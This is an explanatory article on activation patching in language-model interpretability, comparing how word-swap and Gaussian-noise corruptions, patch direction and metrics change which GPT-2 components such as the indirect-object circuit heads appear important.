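# How the choice of corrupted or counterfactual inputs changes activation patching conclusions

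## How activation patching works and the task used to test it

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behavior. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes, the copied value carried information that the output depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis, with small differences in usage. The choice of the second input affects which parts of the network the experiment identifies.

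### The parts of a transformer

Most patching experiments use transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that the rest of the model reads from and adds to.

Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes how much weight to give to that position and the ones before it (researchers say that the head "attends" to them), then adds a transformed copy of what those positions hold. An MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

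$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers write its heads as "layer.head", counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

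### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with a pair of landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris". The researcher saves the activations, meaning the internal values that each component outputs.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output. The answer is now "Rome".
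3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component recalculates as usual.

If the patched run outputs "Paris" again, the component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest. Testing every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, and researchers usually average the results over many pairs.

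The two prompts have to line up token by token, or the patch puts a value from one position into a position with a different role. This requirement still limits which models people study. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) chose a version of Qwen3-4B partly because it answers without reasoning first, which would have shifted the token positions between runs.

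### Measuring the effect

A patch rarely flips the answer outright, so the result needs a continuous measure. The most common is the logit difference (LD), the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one: here, logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives the normalized patching effect:

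$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. For example, if the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 6/10, or 0.6. A negative value means restoring the clean activation pushed the output further from the clean answer. The formula is still in use. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, applies it to logits because they give a steadier score than probabilities.

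Logit difference usefully ignores components that raise both answers' logits equally. A head that makes every city name more likely adds the same amount to "Paris" and "Rome", and the subtraction removes it. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model, because damage lowers the corrupted answer's logit. In the invented example, a patch that removed all preference between the two cities would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5, even though it carried no information about Paris. Examining the two logits separately reveals this problem.

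Some experiments instead use the probability of the clean answer, and measure the patching effect as the rise in that probability from the corrupted run to the patched run. Probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this on the name-prediction task described below. Their corruption had already cut the average probability of the correct name to 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so a negative effect had to be about −0.027 or lower. Head 11.10, which earlier work had shown to work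 against the correct answer, scored −0.022, so they detected it only when they measured logit difference instead.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. As a patching metric, it compares the model's whole output distribution with the one from the clean run, and the patching effect is how much the patch reduces the divergence. This metric doesn't require choosing which answers to compare, and it detects departures from the clean output in either direction. However, it also includes changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the behavior under study.

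### Denoising and noising

The three-run procedure above, called denoising, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the model to keep its answer. In noising, the patching effect is the share of the clean–corrupted gap that the patch removes.

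The two directions need not give mirror-image results. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an imaginary circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a behavior) in which components A and B feed a component C, and C drives the output.

Suppose component C takes input from A and B and gives the right answer only when both hold clean values. Both are wrong in the corrupted run, so restoring A or B alone has no effect, and denoising (patching clean values into the corrupted run) identifies only C. Noising (patching corrupted values into the clean run) identifies all three, because corrupting any one of them breaks the clean run. If C instead needs only one clean input, denoising identifies all three, because restoring either A or B is enough. Noising A or B alone then has no effect, because the other still supplies a clean value, and this makes A and B look unimportant. Real transformers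 contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like the first case, and redundant heads behave like the second.

### Making the corrupted prompt

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models from causal statistics, where mediation analysis measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. To study gender bias, they corrupted prompts by swapping a word. GPT-2 gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", and about 13 times after "The man said that". They then kept the nurse prompt and set individual neurons to the values they take under the man prompt, an example of noising. In a related test on GPT-2 small's attention heads, intervening on 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

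Zhang and Nanda call this kind of corruption symmetric token replacement. The researcher swaps the key words for similar words with the same number of tokens. The result, such as "The Colosseum is in", is still a normal prompt with its own answer, so it also counts as a counterfactual.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the embeddings rather than the words. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual stream state, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, raised it by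 8.7 points.

Gaussian noise is convenient because it doesn't require a matching second sentence. But it also provides no alternative answer for the logit difference, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the matching word swap. They found that the two kinds of corruption can identify different components for the same behavior. Noise at the original strength is still used, for example in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), which studies models that route each token through a few of many specialized MLPs.

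A third method, replacement by unrelated names, comes from the study that set up the standard test task.

### Indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as:

> When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to

The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John is the subject, and his first and second mentions are labeled S1 and S2. A short algorithm solves the task by listing the names, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

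GPT-2 small handles these sentences well, ranking the indirect object above the subject in 99.3 percent of cases across 100,000 examples, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. In a single prompt, that difference would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent. The figures need not conflict, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word above both.

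The task allows several natural corruptions. Changing S2 from "John" to "Mary" gives another valid sentence, now with "John" as the answer. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … Carol". The sentence stays grammatical, but no name repeats, so it no longer has a single correct completion. The heads that patching identifies also depend on which names the corruption changes.

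To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues used a finer version of noising called path patching. They replaced a head's activation with its value from the three-name sentence, but let the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the logits or the input of a particular later head. Starting from the output and working backwards, they arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. These are the classes that do the work in an undisturbed run:

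| Class | Main heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | IO |

At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads produce the same information indirectly. A previous token head has already marked "and" as the word that follows "John", and at the second "John" the induction heads attend to that "and".

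S-inhibition heads carry this information from S2 to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The information consists of the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues found that the position matters more.

Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output. When "John" is suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59.

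Negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary", but they lower her logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later explained head 10.7 more fully. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. This mechanism accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary web text, where it improves the model's predictions overall. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports that the corresponding head in GPT-2 medium instead lowers the logit of the subject's name, which helps with the task.

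Wang and colleagues found the seventh class by accident. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. They labeled eight of these heads backup name movers. This compensation is the "either" case from the imaginary circuit, and it makes the name movers look less important under noising than they are.

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) questioned in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* whether such compensation switches on at all. They varied the strength of the intervention in steps instead of applying it all at once. In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads it could reach responded in proportion to its strength. All seven were counterweights, which oppose the signal even without an intervention. Weakening the signal also weakens their opposition, which looks like compensation. If this is right,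 the amount of apparent compensation depends on how strong a given corruption is.

The published circuit is useful for testing patching methods, but it is incomplete. With every head outside it disabled, it reproduces 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, a measure known as faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the sets they found left the logit differences of the two up to 3.09 apart, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 before any heads were removed. If a patching experiment flags a head outside the circuit's 26, that head may therefore be a real contributor that the original search missed.

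## Why a component shows up only if the corruption changes it

A patch overwrites a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other. If the two activations are the same, the patch changes nothing and the patching effect is exactly zero, even if the behavior depends heavily on the component.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from indirect object identification. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so activations before the changed word are the same in both runs. Previous token heads act at the "and" after the first "John", so patching them there has no effect, even though Wang and colleagues found that the circuit uses them.

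The same applies to everything else the prompts share. Both are English sentences that call for a name, so components that detect English or favor names in general don't show up in the result. Nanda considers this the method's main attraction, because any prompt activates many circuits at once and a closely matched pair filters out most of them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate how the second prompt determines which components patching finds. For "The Colosseum is in", patching from an Italian translation locates components that track the text's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that track the landmark.

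A patching result therefore applies to a specific pair of prompts. A score of zero means that restoring or replacing the component did not change the output for that pair.

### The size of the effect

For small changes, a linear approximation gives the size of the effect. If $a$ is a component's activation and $LD$ the logit difference, then denoising changes the output by about

$$LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}$$

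where the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The first factor is how far the corruption moved the component. The second is how sensitive the output is to that component, and it too depends on the prompt. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs turns the result into a patching effect.

Nanda uses this formula in attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass. In GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to the activation patching results for attention head outputs, but they were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, where the changes are large.

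Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found another failure in Pythia-12B. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes to its inputs barely move it, so the gradient is nearly zero. Replacing those inputs with the ones from another prompt can still change the weight a lot, so a gradient near zero can hide a real effect. But if the activation is the same in both prompts, patching has no effect because it changes nothing.

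### A network with three components

An invented network shows how much the choice of corrupted prompt can matter. Its prompt carries two pieces of information, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. Three components compute

- $h_1 = A$
- $h_2 = B$
- $h_3 = 1$ if A equals B, and 0 otherwise

and the output is $y = h_1 + 2h_2 + 3h_3$. On the clean prompt (1,1) all three components equal 1, so $y = 6$.

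Take (0,1) as the corrupted prompt. Now $h_1$ and $h_3$ are 0, the output is 2, and the gap to the clean run is 4. Restoring $h_1$ raises the output to 3, which is a quarter of the gap. Restoring $h_3$ raises it to 5, or three quarters. Restoring $h_2$ does nothing, because its value was already 1. The same calculation for other corrupted prompts gives these denoising effects:

| Corrupted prompt (A,B) | Output | Effect of $h_1$ | Effect of $h_2$ | Effect of $h_3$ |
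|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 2 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| (0,0) | 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| (5,1) | 7 | 400% | 0% | −300% |

The first three rows cover every normal prompt except the clean one, and each misses a component. The (0,0) row is the most misleading. A still equals B, so the component with the largest weight scores zero, even though changing both inputs looks like the most thorough corruption. A researcher using only that prompt would conclude that the network never compares A with B.

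The percentages also change because the total gap differs between prompts. Restoring $h_3$ adds 3 to the output in both of the first two rows, but that is 75 percent of a gap of 4 and 60 percent of a gap of 5. Using both of those prompts reveals all three components here, though solving for several variables at once is harder in a real model.

In the last row, A is 5, a value that no prompt produces. The output rises to 7, above the clean value of 6, so the gap is −1. Restoring $h_3$ still adds 3, but this moves the output further from 6, and the formula gives −300 percent. A component that helps produce the clean output therefore looks harmful. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence that some corruption methods push real models off-distribution, into behavior unlike anything ordinary inputs produce, and they suspect this can make the resulting claims unreliable.

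Patching also misses heads in real models when the corruption leaves their information in place. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by noising. With a corrupted prompt that contained three unrelated names, induction head 5.5 ranked second. When they swapped the names instead, none of the four induction heads reached the top 26. This is probably because a swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so the output of a head that marks repetition changes much less.

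### Why the direction of the patch matters

In the invented network, noising and denoising give identical scores because the output is a weighted sum, so each component's contribution doesn't depend on the others. The two scores differ when one component's effect depends on another, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's AND and OR circuits.

With both inputs corrupted, noising either one breaks the AND circuit, while denoising either one alone restores nothing. The OR circuit reverses this.

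The asymmetry appears only because the corruption changed both inputs. If the corrupted prompt of the AND circuit changes only A, denoising A restores the output and noising A destroys it, while B, which is the same in both prompts, scores zero in both directions.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the logit of "Prize". If random words replace both, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the word embeddings, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output isn't enough while "Peace" is missing. They suggest adding two sets of corrupted prompts, each replacing only one of the words. When only "Nobel" is replaced, restoring the head's output gives the neuron both words, so denoising also identifies the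 head.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a general version. Let $D$ be the amount of output that denoising a component restores and $N$ the amount that noising it removes. The difference between them is an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. It satisfies

$$|N - D| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change the corruption makes to the component, and $\delta_B$ is the change it makes to everything that bypasses the component in the residual stream. The term $\nabla^2 \Psi$ measures the curvature of the rest of the network, or how far it departs from simple addition. If any of the three is zero, the two directions agree. When both inputs are corrupted and the output is either 0 or 1, the interaction is +1 in the AND circuit and −1 in the OR circuit.

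The bound suggests that the two directions should give more similar results when the prompts are more similar, and the measurements fit this. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two orderings of heads was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.509 when it introduced three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names was only 0.15.

The gap is large for individual heads. These are the average effects over 1,000 pairs with three new names, in units of logit difference, where a positive number means that the head supports the right answer:

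| Head | Class | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 |

The prompts account for much of this. If the clean sentence is about John and Mary and the corrupted one is about Alice, Bob and Carol, restoring head 9.9 adds "Mary" to a run where no other head can supply that name. Restoring head 3.0 adds a signal that a name is repeated, but the corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers have nothing useful to copy. Noising starts from the clean sentence, where head 3.0's signal is needed and other heads can compensate for the loss of 9.9. With noising alone, 9.6, one of the three main name movers, would even appear harmful.

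An obvious remedy is to run both noising and denoising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for the connections between components in GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. The OR connections into a component almost all came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that these heads are interchangeable. AND connections typically joined different functions.

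The labels depend on the cutoff the researcher sets for each direction, and Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers of connections from both. The combined circuits were more complete than those from noising alone, but no more faithful. Patching a component that the corruption leaves unchanged has no effect in either direction, so adding a second direction can't recover it.

### Backup components

Redundancy in a transformer takes two forms, which Nanda calls parallel and serial. In the parallel form, two heads supply the same information and neither depends on the other. In the serial form, a later head contributes little until an earlier one stops working.

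Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares backup heads to a standard puzzle about causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one throw at a time doesn't identify either as a cause. If Suzy's rock hits first, it breaks the bottle, but the bottle would still break without it because Billy's rock arrives a moment later. Mueller places backup heads in the second category because a researcher has to disable the main head to see the backup's effect, just as Billy's throw has a visible effect only when Suzy's is removed.

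McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce this behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70 percent of what the disabled layer had contributed, which leaves a large enough drop to detect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for the effect in individual heads and on ordinary training text, and found it imperfect and noisy.

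Testing heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small, excluding the three name movers, and checks where the eight known backups fall. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one alone scored 0.60, while ranking them by how much that effect grew once the name movers were disabled scored 0.94.

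Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect with or without the name movers. But the effect of head 10.2 grew from +0.05 to +0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

A before-and-after comparison of this kind can't show whether a head switches on or responds gradually, because two points fit either account, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention. On true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they tested 81 units whose outputs favor or suppress words for truth and falsity. The responses of 68 units changed in proportion to the strength of the main signal, and 52 of those units opposed that signal. The responses were proportional only between the values the signal takes on the two prompts and leveled off beyond that range, so an off-distribution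 corruption may produce a different amount of compensation from a normal one.

### What averaging hides

Researchers usually report the mean effect over many prompt pairs, which removes some distortions. For example, "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and Nanda estimates that this adds about 1 to the logit for "John" in GPT-2 small, compared with a total logit difference of about 3. Including each pair in both orders cancels this bias.

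A mean effect can hide variation between pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the mean for 22 of the 26 heads in the published circuit. Backup head 10.6 has a mean of 0.309, and its reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.65. If the effects were normally distributed, restoring this head would lower the logit difference on roughly three pairs in ten, even though it helps on average. Head 3.0 has a mean of 0.000 but a standard deviation of about 0.15, so it does affect individual pairs.

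Kramár and colleagues deal with cancellation by taking the absolute value of each estimated effect before averaging. This keeps components whose effects are positive in some cases and negative in others, but the average no longer shows whether a component helps or hurts.

Both kinds of average depend on the mix of prompts. In the three-component network, equal numbers of the three normal corruptions give $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ average effects of 19, 36 and 45 percent. If 90 percent of the corrupted prompts are (0,0) and the rest are split evenly, the averages become 31, 62 and 7 percent. The most heavily weighted component, $h_3$, falls from first place to last even though the network hasn't changed.

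Averaging activations instead of effects raises a related problem, because the mean removes whatever varies across the prompts and keeps whatever is constant. To disable a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with the mean over a set of reference prompts. Every ordinary sentence in the task contains a repeated name, so a mean over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats. They therefore used reference sentences with three different names.

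Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to list everything that can vary in a task and, where necessary, use several sets of corrupted prompts. They recommend narrow changes while exploring, because a small difference between prompts makes it easier to tell what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they suggest prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then noises all components outside the circuit at once and checks that the behavior persists.

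## Adding noise compared with swapping a word

Swapping "the Eiffel Tower" for "the Colosseum" changes which landmark the prompt names and little else. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "the Eiffel Tower" removes both the landmark's identity and the information that these words name a landmark. The resulting vectors don't resemble the embedding of any word in the vocabulary.

If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, the noised vector has roughly 1 + 9 = 10 times the variance of an ordinary one. The original embedding accounts for only about a tenth of the noised vector's squared length, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 1/√10, or 0.32. The model rescales vectors before they enter its heads and MLPs, but this corrects only their length, not their direction.

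Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of the two methods. On five tasks, they corrupted the same tokens of the same clean prompts with each method.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Testing this with swaps requires matching facts, so Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, and each served once as the clean prompt. On average, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a probability of 49 percent and a logit 6.85 higher than the other prompt's answer.

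They then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. The patching effect had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swaps. Across different window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with swaps. The two methods disagreed whether the effect was measured by probability or logit difference, and the peak was also stronger with noise in GPT-2 large.

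Swapping a word creates a larger gap between the clean and corrupted runs than adding noise does, but that alone wouldn't lower the score. Each pair is run in both directions, so the average logit difference is 6.85 in the clean run and −6.85 in the swapped run, a gap of 13.7. Suppose noise reduces the logit difference to 0, which makes its gap 6.85, and a window of layers contributes 1.37 logits toward whichever answer is right for the prompt. Restoring the window after a swap replaces −1.37 with +1.37, a change of 2.74, which is 20 percent of 13.7. Restoring it after noise replaces 0 with 1.37, which is also 20 percent of the gap. The two methods would therefore agree if the layers' contributions were additive. A difference of 2 to 5 times suggests that the effect of restoring these layers depends on what the corruption did to the rest of the network.

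Restoring a window of several layers at once also contributes to the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, the peak was weak or absent even with noise. In the original setting, which used noise and measured probability, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. One possible reason is that restoring several layers at once keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them. Another is that the layers together carry out a computation that none can do alone.

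Swaps give more support than noise to the other half of the hypothesis, that the last subject token is special. Measured by probability, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens with swaps, but only 1.74 times with noise. Measured by logit difference, the ratio was 1.22 with swaps and 0.77 with noise, so the middle tokens appeared more important than the last one under noise.

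### Arithmetic in GPT-J

Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J two solved problems and a third to complete. They corrupted both numbers in the third problem, either with noise or by substituting other random numbers, and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. They included only problems that the model had solved correctly.

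For addition and subtraction, swaps concentrated the effect in particular layers up to 4 times as sharply as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed, even though the model and the type of prompt were the same. Zhang and Nanda describe this sensitivity to the corruption method as rather unpredictable.

The choice of metric can exaggerate the contrast. In earlier work on this task, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan used a metric that includes the rise in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. After a swap, the probability in the corrupted run is usually tiny. If a patch raised it from 0.001 to 0.101, the ratio would be 100, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 would give a ratio of 1, even though both patches add 0.1. Zhang and Nanda saw an extremely pronounced peak when they used this metric with swapped numbers, and they attributed it mainly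 to the small denominator.

### Which heads each method detects

In the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the subject ("John"). They either added noise to it or replaced it with "Mary", then patched each head of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts. They again set the cutoff for detection at two standard deviations from the mean.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
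|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

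With logit difference, the only disagreement is duplicate token head 3.0, probably because noise removes the repetition that a swap preserves.

The two methods differ more under the other metrics. Adding noise no longer detects S-inhibition head 8.10 or name mover 9.9, and it makes head 0.10 look harmful. With probability as the metric, noise does detect head 11.10, which swapping missed, because noise left the correct name with an average probability of 0.13 instead of 0.03, so the probability could drop further. Both methods missed two of the three main name movers, but this result depends on which name the researcher corrupts.

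The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", for which any ending above 45 is correct. The swap replaced 45 with 01. In Zhang and Nanda's results for GPT-2 small, the heads that the two methods found overlap more than the paper's description of them as "mostly disjoint" suggests. With logit difference as the metric, the swap found five helpful heads (6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4), and noise found three of these plus two others (0.9 and 8.10). With probability as the metric, noise found two of the three helpful heads that the swap found, and with KL divergence it found three of the four.

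The extra detections are a bigger problem for noise. With logit difference, adding noise also marked heads 6.1, 8.6 and 9.5 as harmful, while swapping a word marked no heads as harmful. With the same noise, head 6.1 appeared helpful under probability and KL divergence. Earlier circuit studies had used more elaborate methods to identify heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. With logit difference, the swap found all four, while noise found two.

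In the docstring task, a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Zhang and Nanda corrupted that name where it first appears, using either noise or a swap, and recorded the position at which each head mattered. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy the name to the end of the prompt, were detected with both corruptions and every metric, usually with the largest effects. The two corruptions agreed exactly when the metric was probability, but noise produced twice as many detections as the swap when the metric was logit difference.

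The following counts include both helpful and harmful heads and are based on logit difference. For the docstring task, they are counts of head-position pairs.

| Task | Detected with swap | Detected with noise | Detected with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Greater-than | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Docstring | 7 | 14 | 4 |

These totals depend on the cutoff. A head near two standard deviations can appear in only one column because its own effect changed slightly, or because the effects of other heads became more spread out.

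### The off-distribution explanation

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms by giving its layers inputs unlike any they received in training. They support this with three observations from the indirect object task.

On a clean prompt, head 0.10, in the first layer, acts as a duplicate token head and helps the model. After noise was added, restoring the head's clean output made the answer worse. Noise largely removed the head's usual attention pattern, plausibly because a first-layer head reads the noised embedding directly. But this disruption can't fully explain the negative effect, because the patch replaces the head's output with the clean one. Perhaps later components process a correct signal badly when the rest of their input is damaged.

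The name movers also respond differently to the two corruptions. On clean prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Swapping a word reverses the roles of "John" and "Mary", but the pattern stays the same, with attention going to the new indirect object. Adding noise splits their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the first mention of the subject.

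Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally tell the name movers which name to avoid. This recovered the full normalized logit difference (1.04) and nearly restored the name movers' attention when the input had been corrupted by swapping a word, but it recovered only 0.49 and left their attention abnormal when the input had been corrupted with noise.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unnatural input, because noise removes the repeated name while the swap causes a different name to repeat. No name repeats in the normal sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, Carol gave a book to" either, so there is no obvious reason for the name movers to attend more to "Mary" than to "John". It would be unsurprising if their attention were divided between the two, so the figures of 0.26 and 0.21 are weak evidence that noise breaks anything.

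The S-inhibition result is harder to explain this way, because the restored heads should suppress "John" regardless of which name the corruption removed. Repeating the experiment with Carol's sentence would help show why restoring them failed under noise. If restoring the same heads recovered the full logit difference there, then the noise itself caused the failure.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) provides some indirect support. Its experiments test whether models can say which of two sentences was disturbed. A model that can do this must represent the noise differently from ordinary text, but this doesn't show that the noise disrupts a particular circuit.

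Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They think adding noise may lead to illusory results, but they say they are not claiming that existing results from noise are illusory or inflated. They recommend swapping words whenever possible and accept noise when no suitable word of equal length exists.

### When unnatural activations mislead

Swapping a word guarantees that the corrupted run is normal, but the patched run still mixes two runs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such mixtures often fall outside the natural distribution.

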